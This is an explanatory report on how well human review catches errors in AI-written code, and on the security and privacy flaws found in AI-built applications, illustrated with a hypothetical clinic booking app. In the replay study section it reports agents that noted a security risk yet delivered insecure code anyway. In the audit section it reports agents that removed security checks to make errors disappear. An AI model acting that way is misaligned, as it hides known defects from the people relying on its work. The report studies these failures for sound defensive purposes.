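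Almost all the participants (97.8%) used AI to write code, which may explain why disclosing AI use didn't harm the author. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which AI use did lower ratings, but mainly among reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they noticed the AI label. The effect of the job title is more worrying for the clinics. A principal engineer's name could make the refund code look more trustworthy, though a principal engineer is no more likely than a junior one to know the clinics' refund policy.

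### What developers say about their own reviews

Many developers try to check AI-written code against what the client asked for. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of the 203 developers said they compared an agent's output with the requirements, more than inspected the changed lines (56%) or relied on automated tests (38%). Only 21% relied on another developer to review the code. Developers also step in while the agent is working, and the most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.

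Among the same developers, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had trouble reviewing large or multi-file changes. Of the 202 who answered a question about pace, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code. Half of the respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

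Of the developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved some of the agent's actions without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

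All these figures are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The figures also omit the errors that matter most here, because a developer who approved a misread requirement without noticing can't report it.

### What people add to a review

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of AI agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements to the code. Human reviewers did this too, but they also discussed tests, explained how things worked, and asked the author to clarify the purpose of a change. A question such as "Do late cancellations get a full refund too?" can reveal a missing rule even if the reviewer doesn't know the answer.

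A question in a code review only helps if somebody replies. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI agent started ended after its first comment. When people reviewed AI-written code, they exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments than when they reviewed code written by other people. That could mean AI-written code gets closer attention, or that it takes more work to understand and correct.

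Projects adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that AI agents suggested. Adoption doesn't reliably show whether a suggestion was right, because developers may ignore a bot's good advice or accept a colleague's poor advice out of politeness. The study is large, but only 6,519 of its conversations, or 2.3%, involved people reviewing AI-written code.

AI reviewers notice things that people miss. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It raised many additional quality issues, but only about 40% were meaningful, and someone still had to sort those from the rest. None of these comparisons measured whether human or AI reviewers recognized a misunderstood business rule.

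### The missing experiment

Few, if any, experiments have measured how often people catch a misread requirement in AI-written code. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their files but didn't record whether participants found them. Butler and colleagues used code with up to four planted bugs but measured participants' opinions of the code and its author. Some participants left no comments even on the faulty code, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

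In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Zietsman planted violations of domain conventions, but only AI models reviewed them. METR's maintainers reviewed real changes with no planted misreadings. There is therefore no good human miss rate to compare with the 45% or more of wrong patches that Claude models accepted in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

In a useful experiment, developers would review code that breaks an unwritten rule like the clinics' refund policy. Half of them would learn the rule beforehand, and some would have far more changes to review per hour than others. The results would show how much catching the error depends on knowing the business and how much on having time to read the code.

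### HULA: approving the plan before the code

If reviewers see the code too late, a company can ask them to approve the agent's plan before it writes the code. Atlassian, which makes the project-management software Jira, began trying this with its own engineers in 2024. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, called HULA. An engineer chose a task in Jira, and HULA proposed which files to change and how. The engineer could edit the plan, ask for a new one or approve it. HULA then wrote the code, which the engineer could send back with further instructions or submit as a pull request for colleagues to review.

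Over two months, the tasks progressed as follows:

| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer started HULA | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged the pull request | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved most of the plans, but only 13% of the approved plans (56 of 433) led to merged code. The largest loss came after HULA had written the code, when engineers submitted a pull request for only one task in four. The figures count everyone who stopped as a dropout. Some may have found errors they hadn't foreseen in the plan, and others may have lost interest or done the work themselves.

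The engineers' opinions of the plans were also less favourable than the approval rate suggests. In a survey of 109 people who had used HULA to generate code, 41% agreed that its planned changes matched the task description. The survey and the usage figures cover different groups, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But an engineer may well approve an imperfect plan just to see what code it produces.

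Takerngsaksiri and colleagues suspect that short task descriptions were part of the problem. The median description at Atlassian was 75 tokens long, compared with 295 in SWE-bench Verified, because coworkers shared much of the context in meetings and chats. HULA found an average of 30% of the files that needed changing on Atlassian's tasks, compared with 86% on the benchmark. The Atlassian tasks also involved more programming languages and larger changes, so the descriptions can't explain the whole difference. Engineers could add the missing information themselves, but 14 of the survey's respondents complained about the effort.

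HULA ran on GPT-4, so its success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. Atlassian later reported about 900 merged pull requests in *Introducing HULA*. A follow-up paper, *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents* (2025), reports that the code was hard to evaluate because running the tests was expensive and AI graders scored it inconsistently.

Atlassian sells a coding agent called Rovo Dev. Its *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that projects that adopted the agent merged 19% more pull requests a month than similar projects that didn't. The company says that quality looks stable but has yet to be measured rigorously. So it can show that teams merge more code, but not whether the extra code does what people need.

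Plan approval would work for the clinics' problem if the manager approved the plan. The step "refund the full price" is in plain language, and the manager could correct it quickly. At Atlassian, though, the approver was the software engineer assigned to the task, and a developer in that position at the clinics might approve the step without hesitation.

### Two incidents from March 2026

It is hard to find clear public examples of an AI-written change that people reviewed, approved and released with the wrong behaviour, because companies rarely publish enough of a faulty change's history to show who wrote it, who reviewed it and what they knew. Two incidents from March 2026 come close to being clear examples.

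The better documented case affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to speed up sessions resumed after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning from the session once. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), it also did so on every later turn, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive".

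Anthropic reports that the change passed multiple human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. It was one of three changes behind six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and the company had fixed all three by 20 April.

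It isn't clear that an AI wrote this change, so the incident is evidence about code review and not about AI-written code. It also differs from the clinics' case, because Anthropic's developers knew what they wanted the software to do. The error appeared only over several turns, where several components of the system met. Reviewers need to know the requirement to review code well, but knowing it isn't always enough.

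Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours, but AI's role in them is disputed. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer acting on inaccurate information caused it, not faulty AI-written code. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression and doesn't establish that poor review caused the outages.

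### Safeguard or formality

Some researchers consider human review essential because people supply context that an agent lacks, while others expect it to become a formality as the amount of code grows. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes furthest toward replacing human review. It proposes that agents check every change for test coverage, security and style, and that people approve only high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. Developers would spend their time stating requirements precisely and stepping in when an agent is uncertain or the stakes are high.

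Some evidence supports human review. People interrupt agents that misunderstand a task, and they ask about the purpose of a change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. These results show that people contribute knowledge, mostly while directing the work, but not that someone who sees only the finished code can contribute as much.

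There is also good evidence that reviewers are under pressure. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. If a team merges 19% more pull requests, as the Rovo Dev users did, and its reviewers have no extra time, each pull request gets 16% less review time on average (1 / 1.19 = 0.84). AI reviews may not make up the difference. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of the automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

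Atlassian sells tools for human approval, but its *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* also warns that people who have to approve too many harmless steps start to approve without reading. It recommends fewer checkpoints, placed where a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to undo. It adds that the number of approvals shows only that a person was present, not that they caught anything.

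Rahman and colleagues found, however, that many reviewers set conditions before they will look at an AI-written change. Two thirds wanted the tests to pass first, and 57% wanted a clear description of the change or its purpose. Even when all automated checks had passed, only 7.5% said they would be likely to accept complex new features from an AI without further explanation, compared with 11.7% for features written by people. The questions about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation, so the researchers warn that the effect of AI authorship itself may be smaller than this gap suggests.

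Those conditions protect reviewers from careless submissions, but the clinics' pull request would easily meet them. Its tests pass, and the full refund is clear from its description. A reviewer who asks for an explanation may catch the error if the manager answers. If the agent answers instead, it will probably reply that the request called for a refund.

The value of human review depends largely on whether anyone has written the requirement down precisely. If someone has, machines can do much of the checking, and routine human review adds less. If nobody has, relying on agents fails, and so does relying on approval from a developer who doesn't know the business. The evidence doesn't show how quickly human reviewers' accuracy falls as volume grows, but it suggests that a short review by someone who knows the refund policy would be more useful than a long one by someone who doesn't.

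### Who answers for an approval

Atlassian says that a person is always accountable for an agent's work. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 42% of respondents required evidence that a known person would maintain an AI-written change before they would review it. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

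When a refund goes wrong, the clinics can see from the approval whom to ask, but not whether that person could have prevented the error. The developer who approved the refund code had never heard of the 48-hour rule. The manager knew the rule but never saw the code or a late cancellation. The agent can't compensate the clinics for their losses, but if the clinics blame only the developer, they will still have nobody who knows the refund rules checking refunds.

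It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they could have known and had agreed to check. The developer should answer for approving code without reading it, or for noticing that late cancellations earned a full refund without asking whether that was right. Whoever set up the process should answer for releasing software that handles payments without involving anyone who knew the payment rules. Legal liability is a separate matter that depends on contracts and national law. The clinics may owe their patients a correction regardless of who was at fault.

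Reviewers could record this division in their approvals. "Approved" alone suggests that someone has checked everything. If the reviewer writes "Code matches the request; refund policy not confirmed with the clinics," the next person can see what is still open, and the manager has a reason to check the policy before the first patient cancels.

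## The security failures to expect first

Under the clinics' second rule, only the patient and staff at the appointment's clinic may see or cancel it. This is an example of access control, which means the rules about who may read or change which data and the code that enforces them. A developer can't guess the clinics' refund policy, but almost any developer who thought about it would know that one patient shouldn't be able to cancel another's visit. An agent could also supply most of this rule from general knowledge, but nothing in the request, the tests or the finished button would show that the rule is needed.

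### Rules about what must not happen

People usually ask for software by saying what it should do, while most security rules say what it must not do. Suppose the clinics' patients log in to a website. When a patient presses the cancellation button, her browser sends the server the number of the appointment, and the server runs this code:

```
def cancel(user, number):
    appointment = find_appointment(number)
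    appointment.status = "cancelled"
    refund(appointment.payment, 80)
```

The server knows who she is but never compares her with the patient on the appointment. If her own visit is number 1041 and she changes the number in the request to 1042, the server cancels a stranger's visit. If the page that displays appointments has the same gap, she can also read the stranger's details. Logging in establishes who somebody is, which security engineers call authentication. Deciding what that person may do is a separate step, authorization, and here it takes two more lines before the cancellation:

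```
    if user != appointment.patient and user not in appointment.clinic.staff:
        raise Forbidden
```

Even when an agent adds a permission check, it may write the wrong one. If the check tests only whether the user is a member of staff, a receptionist at one clinic can cancel visits at every other clinic in the group.

Suppose 1,000 patients have one appointment each. There are a million ways to pair a patient with an appointment, and the rule that patients can access only their own appointments allows 1,000 of them. A demonstration uses one of the allowed pairs, and so does any test that books a visit and then cancels it. Code that checks the rule and code that doesn't behave differently only in the other 999,000 cases, so every functional test can pass without testing whether the rule is enforced.

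Ordinary use doesn't expose the gap either. A patient will phone the clinic if she can't cancel her own visit, but she will probably never find out that she can cancel somebody else's.

### Three meanings of "first"

The first security failure could mean the most common one at launch, the one someone discovers soonest, or the one that does harm soonest. At the clinics, these might be three different failures. The missing check is there from the start but could go unnoticed for years. If the agent left the payment company's password in the web page's code, someone might find it within days. The wrong refund costs money the first time a patient cancels late, even without an attacker.

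Audits of code show which flaws are common, and scans of live websites show what an outsider can find. Harm is harder to study, because researchers learn of it only if a victim notices it and somebody publishes it.

Four conditions should bring a failure forward:

- The default is open, so that data stays unprotected until somebody adds a rule.
- The flaw is invisible in normal use.
- Anyone on the internet can reach it.
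- A program can find it cheaply on thousands of sites.

The last condition can matter more than how common a flaw is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scanner visits every site once a month and detects an open database four times out of five. It would find an open database after 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 months on average. A flaw in the refund logic might be found only by a curious person, who visits every two years and spots it half the time, so it would last 2 / 0.5 = 4 years on average.

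Most security flaws are invisible in normal use, and anyone on the internet can reach most of them on a public website. The expected order below therefore depends mainly on the default and on how much effort it takes to find each flaw.

| Expected place | Failure | Open by default? | Cheap to find automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing access control | Often | Yes, if no login is needed |
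| 2 | Secrets, such as passwords and service keys, in code that runs in the visitor's browser | No, somebody has to put them there | Yes, many have a recognizable format |
| 3 | Unchecked input, which a database or browser may treat as a command | Often | Often |
| 4 | Abuse of business rules, such as a server that accepts whatever price the browser sends | Yes, until somebody writes the rule | Seldom, because a scanner doesn't know the right price |
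| 5 | Subtler flaws, such as response times that reveal information | Yes | Seldom |

### An audit of 200 live applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) provides the best test of this order. The researchers began with 74,800 public code repositories that contained traces of Claude Code or of Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions. They kept 9,041 in which an AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and written at least 90% of the commits and of the lines of code. About 96% of these were web applications, and 984 of those were online. The researchers audited a random sample of 200.

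1. Two coding agents, each with two different sets of security instructions, audited every application. Their 800 reports listed 11,150 possible flaws.
2. The researchers merged duplicates and confirmed that an AI had introduced each flaw, which left 2,125.
3. Another agent traced whether an outsider could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site. This left 1,287.
4. Two of the researchers examined each remaining case separately and kept it only if both judged it exploitable. The final count was 1,186.

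Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and those had a median of six. The researchers rated 66% of the flaws critical or high in severity. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information because of broken access control.

The table shows the main categories, which come from OWASP, a non-profit organization for software security.

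| Category | Flaws | Applications affected (%) | Rated critical or high (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64.0 | 79 |
| Injection (unchecked input) | 199 | 54.0 | 74 |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5 | 71 |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5 | 79 |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5 | 56 |
| Supply chain failures | 73 | 28.0 | 62 |
| Insecure design | 62 | 25.0 | 39 |

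Missing access control is still the first failure to expect, but unchecked input moves up to second, and login failures, which weren't on the list, come third. Practitioners quoted in SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* also name insecure logins, excessive permissions and poorly checked input among the usual problems.

Exposed secrets probably fall to fourth place. Deng and colleagues don't count them separately, but mention them in connection with both cryptographic and supply chain failures. Those two categories together contain 185 flaws, fewer than injection alone, and many of those flaws don't involve secrets. However, 46% of the cryptographic failures were critical, compared with 21% of the access control failures, so an exposed secret may do more damage than an access control flaw once somebody finds it.

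Abuse of business rules probably falls mostly under insecure design, which is near the bottom of the list. But an auditor who doesn't know a business can't recognize most violations of its rules. The clinics' code could refund 80 euros to everyone and still pass such an audit with no findings.

The auditors probably missed few ordinary flaws. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the reports and found nothing new. On a deliberately vulnerable practice application, the auditors' method found 96% of the known flaws. It is less clear how closely the sample resembles business software. All the code was public, and in the wider collection the median application had about 8,000 lines and took eight days from first commit to last. The 91% therefore applies to quickly built, mostly unreviewed applications, not to all software that an AI helped write.

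### Why the protections were missing

Deng and colleagues also traced each flaw through the code, its comments and its history to find out how it arose.

| Cause | Share of flaws (%) | What it would look like at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| A security rule that nobody stated | 55.5 | The server never compares the user with the patient |
| A design meant for a demonstration | 14.7 | A placeholder login accepts a fixed password |
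| Protection added in one place but not others | 9.3 | The new cancellation page has a check and the older calendar page doesn't |
| A repair that weakened security | 8.4 | The agent removes a check to get rid of an error message |
| A step left to the user | 6.1 | The agent expects the manager to replace a default password |
| An unfinished task that was never completed | 4.2 | A comment says to verify passwords later |
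| An invented technical fact | 1.1 | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist |
| An unsafe instruction | 0.8 | The manager asks for a secret key to be stored in the page |

So more than half of the flaws broke a rule that was necessary for safety but missing from the request. The researchers inferred this mostly without seeing the users' conversations with the agents, so some users may have stated a rule that the agent ignored. Unsafe instructions may also be more common than 0.8%, because they leave evidence only if somebody saves them with the code.

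The other causes show why one correct check isn't enough. In one application, the agent wrote code to verify an access key and applied it to a new group of functions, but left 11 older ones unprotected. Another application went live without password verification, with a comment in the login code saying to add it later and "just log them in" for now.

### Newer models and a better prompt

Deng and colleagues replayed 70 of these flaws to see whether newer models avoid them. They restored each application to its state before the flaw, asked an agent to build the same feature, and checked whether the same or a similar flaw came back. They replayed each flaw three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. The standard condition used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and a short request in the style of a non-expert.

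| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25.7 |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5 |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2 |
| Request for well-structured code | 22.9 |
| Request to review the changes | 23.8 |
| Request for code "ready for production" | 11.0 |
| Added security instructions | 11.9 |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7 |

Switching from the mid-range model to the strongest didn't change the rate, but asking for production-ready code cut it by more than half. The agents evidently knew many of the missing rules but applied them only when something in the request called for it. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk, often in a warning or a comment, and delivered the insecure code anyway.

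The result for detailed requests suggests that writing everything down may not make software more secure. The researchers concluded from the agents' records that detailed technical instructions made the agents follow the request more literally and use their own judgement less. A manager who specifies a button's colour, the database fields and the confirmation email, but not who may press the button, could end up with a less secure feature than a manager who writes a single sentence.

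These rates don't measure how secure the new code was overall, because the researchers looked only for the original flaw. A return rate of 26% also doesn't prove that newer models are four times safer, because the researchers replayed only cases that an earlier agent had failed, and some of those failures would disappear by chance alone. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, three identical runs gave different outcomes.

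### Working code and secure code

The flaws in that audit were often basic. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on mistakes that the developers of established projects had missed. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. They built each task from a change that had repaired a security flaw in an open-source Python project. They went back to the version before the repair, removed the flawed feature, and asked an agent to write it from a description that didn't mention security. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether it was secure.

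With the agent framework SWE-agent, the results were:

| Model | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Insecure share of working solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 | 11.8 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1 | 12.9 | 65 |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5 | 5.4 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3 | 6.5 | 64 |

Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 106 of the 186 tasks, but 84 of those solutions were insecure. Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as its predecessor, but about the same share of its working solutions were insecure. In this benchmark, models improved faster at building features than at securing them.

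One task asked for a Django function that verifies a password. Claude 4 Sonnet's version gave the right answer every time, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The safe version does extra work in that case so that every response takes about the same time. Without that delay, an outsider could learn from the response times which usernames exist. No user would notice the difference, and a developer would have to know about this kind of attack to look for it.

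Hints helped much less in Zhao and colleagues' study than in the replay experiment. The standard instructions already reminded agents to consider security, and also naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised Claude's share of working and secure solutions only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, that share was 14.5%, and the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. A reminder may be enough to make an agent hash a password or check a login, but not to make it handle a subtle flaw correctly.

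Every task in the benchmark contains a known trap, so the results don't show that 79% of ordinary AI-written features are insecure. The newest model in these results, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025. The replay experiment with the GPT-5.6 models is more recent but covers easier flaws, so it is unclear how well current models would do on the harder ones.

### Lovable and row-level security

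Lovable's customers have repeatedly published applications with open databases. Many of these applications store their data with Supabase, a database provider. As KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) explains, the visitor's browser contacts the database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. The key is meant to be public, so protecting the data depends on row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which rows each visitor may read or change.

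Suppose the clinics' application worked this way. The table shows who could read the list of appointments under three different rules.

| Rule in the database | A stranger sees | Another patient sees | Does the demonstration work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every appointment | Every appointment | Yes |
| Any logged-in user may read | Nothing | Every appointment | Yes |
| Only the patient and that clinic's staff may read | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

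In May 2025 a flaw of this type in Lovable's applications was added to the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. According to the entry, reproduced on Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), insufficient row-level security let attackers read or write to the databases of generated sites without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The *statement on CVE 2025 48757* (2025) lists exposed tables of users, transactions and subscriptions, as well as keys to outside services. The scan behind the statement examined only homepages, so it couldn't detect what a logged-in visitor might reach.

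Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application. The argument has some merit, since the manager can know that the clinics want receptionists to see only their own clinic's appointments, and Lovable can't. But she can't check a rule in a database that she doesn't know exists. According to Supabase's *Customer Stories*, Lovable's users "never ask for a database"; they describe an idea, and Lovable decides what the application needs and creates it.

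Customers know who should see the data, but the supplier sets the default and could keep every table closed until somebody states who may read it. The manager would then notice a missing rule at once, because the first demonstration would show an empty page. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a vendor's sales page, Supabase stopped making new tables available to browsers by default on 30 October 2026, though existing tables keep their settings. Even with a closed default, an agent that sees the empty page may fix it by opening the table to everyone. Repairs of that kind account for 8.4% of the flaws in the audit by Deng and colleagues.

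### Two failures in early 2026

A rule can also exist but be wrong. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* describes a Lovable-built application for creating exam questions and managing grades. Its access logic was reversed, so it blocked legitimate users and let in strangers, who could read data, delete accounts and change grades. The exposed data included 14,928 email addresses. The researcher who found the flaw said Lovable had closed his first report without acting on it. Unlike a missing rule, this mistake also blocked legitimate users, so testing an ordinary login could have caught it.

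In April 2026 an anonymous user showed that a flaw in Lovable's own platform let anyone with a free account read other customers' code and their conversations with the AI. SQ Magazine attributes the flaw to a missing ownership check, the same kind of gap as in the clinics' cancellation code. Lovable denied a breach, according to Sifted's *Lovable denies mass data breach* (2026), while the user said that somebody had reported the bug 48 days earlier.

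Part of the dispute was about what "public" meant. In a statement reposted by CommunityOne, Lovable said that conversations on public projects should have been private, and that it had accidentally made them public again in February while reorganizing its permissions. Researchers reported the problem, but the outside partners who screened the reports closed them because they thought showing the conversations was "the intended behaviour". The reports correctly described what the software did, but they didn't get the flaw fixed because the screeners didn't know what the software was supposed to do.

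### The November 2026 reports

Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, published a much larger analysis with the newspaper Handelsblatt in November 2026. KIberblick reports that the firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in, and in 7,403 projects those records included email addresses.

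Sending records without a login isn't necessarily a leak, since a shop has to show its products to everyone. Crissy Field also warns that some of the email addresses were public contacts or test data and that the archive isn't a representative sample. The 7,403 sites, or 21% of those examined, are therefore only possible leaks. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, puts the number of leaking applications at about 4,000, but KIberblick's account doesn't include that figure.

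The examples that leave little doubt include more than 200,000 chat messages from a forum, over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers. The researchers didn't download whole databases, so the exposed collections may be larger. Crissy Field sells security reviews and benefits from alarming results, but the caveats in its report make the findings more credible. Lovable called the problem industry-wide.

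### What outsiders find first

Other scans support Lovable's point that the problem extends beyond its own customers. Red Access, an Israeli security firm, found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other files made with four AI tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting, and that search engines had indexed many of them. Anyone could find those with a web search, without writing a scanner or breaking in.

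In November, another security firm found 35,578 applications made with xAI's Grok that people could open without signing in. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that many were harmless, but that the exposed material included a hospital's staff roster and a clinical briefing about a patient in intensive care. *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 30 organizations had internal data exposed, in addition to companies affiliated with xAI.

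The most alarming percentages often mix serious flaws with minor ones. *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps*, by Symbiotic Security, which sells code security, reports that 98% of the apps had at least one flaw. Its figures for specific flaws are more useful to the clinics. It found that 172 of the apps (16%) let anyone delete records without logging in, and only 39 (4%) had tables that anyone could read in full.

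The audit and the scans together suggest two different orders.

| Place | Most common at launch | Probably discovered soonest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing access control | Data or whole applications open without a login |
| 2 | Unchecked input | Secrets in browser code |
| 3 | Login failures | Unchecked input and login failures |
| 4 | Secrets and other cryptographic failures | Missing ownership checks behind a login |
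| 5 | Abuse of business rules, as far as auditors can see it | Abuse of business rules and subtler flaws |

The first column follows the audit by Deng and colleagues. The second relies more on judgement, because the scans show what outsiders can find but not how long it took them. Open data comes first there because scans of several products have found many cases of it. The clinics' missing check falls lower in this column because a scanner would need an account and would have to detect that the appointment returned was somebody else's.

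AI may be reducing the effort those harder discoveries take. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8* describes a flaw that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in Supabase's own code. The server checked an organization's privacy setting and then opened a project without verifying that the project belonged to that organization. Finding this flaw requires understanding how two pieces of data should relate, which simple scanners can't do. If such models become widely available to attackers, they will probably find missing ownership checks sooner.

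There isn't enough evidence to rank failures by how soon they do harm. Most of these reports describe data that strangers could have read, but don't show that criminals used it. Handelsblatt reports that thieves could have exploited the Lovable applications for at least a year, not that they did. For a business, the earliest loss may well come from a wrong rule about money, since ordinary customers trigger it by accident.

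### Do human developers do any better?

People left databases open long before they could ask an AI to build an application. Check Point Research's *mobile app developers misconfiguration of third party services* described a taxi app whose database exposed passengers' names, phone numbers and locations to strangers. In 2024 a security team found about 125 million exposed records across 900 applications that used Google's Firebase, a service that browsers and phones can contact directly. Willison (2024), in *18th March 2024*, finds it unsurprising that many development teams make mistakes with Firebase's security rules.

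Professionals also do not always fix the flaws they know about. SC Media UK reports that in a survey by Checkmarx, which sells security testing, 75% of firms admitted they sometimes or frequently release code they know to be vulnerable.

These cases show that the mistakes are old, but not that people and agents make them equally often. SusVibes can't settle the question because it includes only features that people first wrote insecurely. The original developers would therefore score 0% on its security tests. This selection makes an agent's 11.8% look good by comparison, and it means the benchmark can't measure how often people write insecure code.

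Deng and colleagues list OWASP's figures next to their own but warn against comparing them, because the two datasets differ in what they include and how testers looked for flaws. Four AI audits of an application's full source code, for example, will find far more than a routine scan. Broken access control affected 64% of the AI-built applications and 3.7% of those in OWASP's data, but this does not establish that the AI-built ones are 17 times worse.

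Two scans of Supabase sites are also hard to compare. UpGuard, a security company, checked about 300,000 websites of all kinds and found 16,326 databases (about 5%) with tables that anyone could read, according to Abbi Labs. Of these, 9,104 exposed personal data, or 3% of the websites checked. Crissy Field's figure for Lovable is much higher, at 21%, but UpGuard requested one particular table from each site, while Crissy Field looked at everything a page sent and counted any email address. UpGuard's websites presumably also included AI-built ones.

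A fair comparison would give the same requests to professional developers and to agents, and have auditors examine the results without knowing who wrote them. None of these studies did that, so it remains unknown whether AI-written code is less secure than human code for the same job.

The number of applications has certainly grown. Lovable reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to Deng and colleagues. If 3% of applications exposed personal data, whether people or agents wrote them, ten times as many applications would mean ten times as many exposures.

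Some applications now also belong to people who have no developer to help them. After the Firebase scan, only 24% of the site owners whom the researchers contacted fixed the problem, even though most of those applications had developers who could change the security rules. A clinic manager who receives such a warning about an application she made herself may not understand it, and the agent that wrote the code will act on it only if she asks.

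## The privacy failures to expect first

Even if the clinics repair their access control so that only the patient and that clinic's staff can open an appointment, the software can still break the third rule, that only clinicians may see the reason for a visit. Security keeps out people who have no right to the data. Privacy also covers what an organization does with data it holds legitimately, including how much it collects, where it copies the data, whom it shares the data with and how long it keeps them.

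### One function, two leaks

When a patient cancels, the software has to inform the front desk and the payment company. An agent might write one function for both:

```
def send_appointment(appointment, recipient):
    record = appointment.all_fields()
    try:
        recipient.post(record)
    except ConnectionError:
        log.error(f"Could not send {record}")
```

To make a refund, the payment company needs to know which payment to return and how much. This function also sends it the patient's date of birth, the doctor's name and the reason for the visit. If the connection fails, the same information goes into the error log. These details reach people who don't need them even though the connection is encrypted, the payment company is the right recipient, and only authorized developers can open the log.

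The agent's tests use a stand-in for the payment company that accepts any data. One test checks that the stand-in receives the refund order, and another cuts the connection and checks that the log has a new entry. Both pass. To catch the leak, a test would have to fail when an extra field appears, and people write such a test only if they know the field doesn't belong there.

The payment company receives a reason for a visit with the first cancellation, but the log receives one only when a connection fails. If a connection fails once in 200 cancellations, and the clinics handle 20 cancellations a day, the first reason will reach the log after about ten working days on average.

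### What the law asks for

Article 5 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) lists six principles for handling personal data, and only the last is about security. The others require an organization to handle data lawfully, fairly and openly, use it for stated purposes, collect no more than it needs, keep it accurate, and stop storing it in identifiable form once the purpose is fulfilled. The organization must also be able to show that it complies.

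A patient gives the reason for a visit so that a doctor can prepare. Under Article 5, personal data must be "limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of its use. The payment company doesn't need the reason for the visit to issue a refund, so the clinics would find it hard to justify sending it, even if the company never looked at it.

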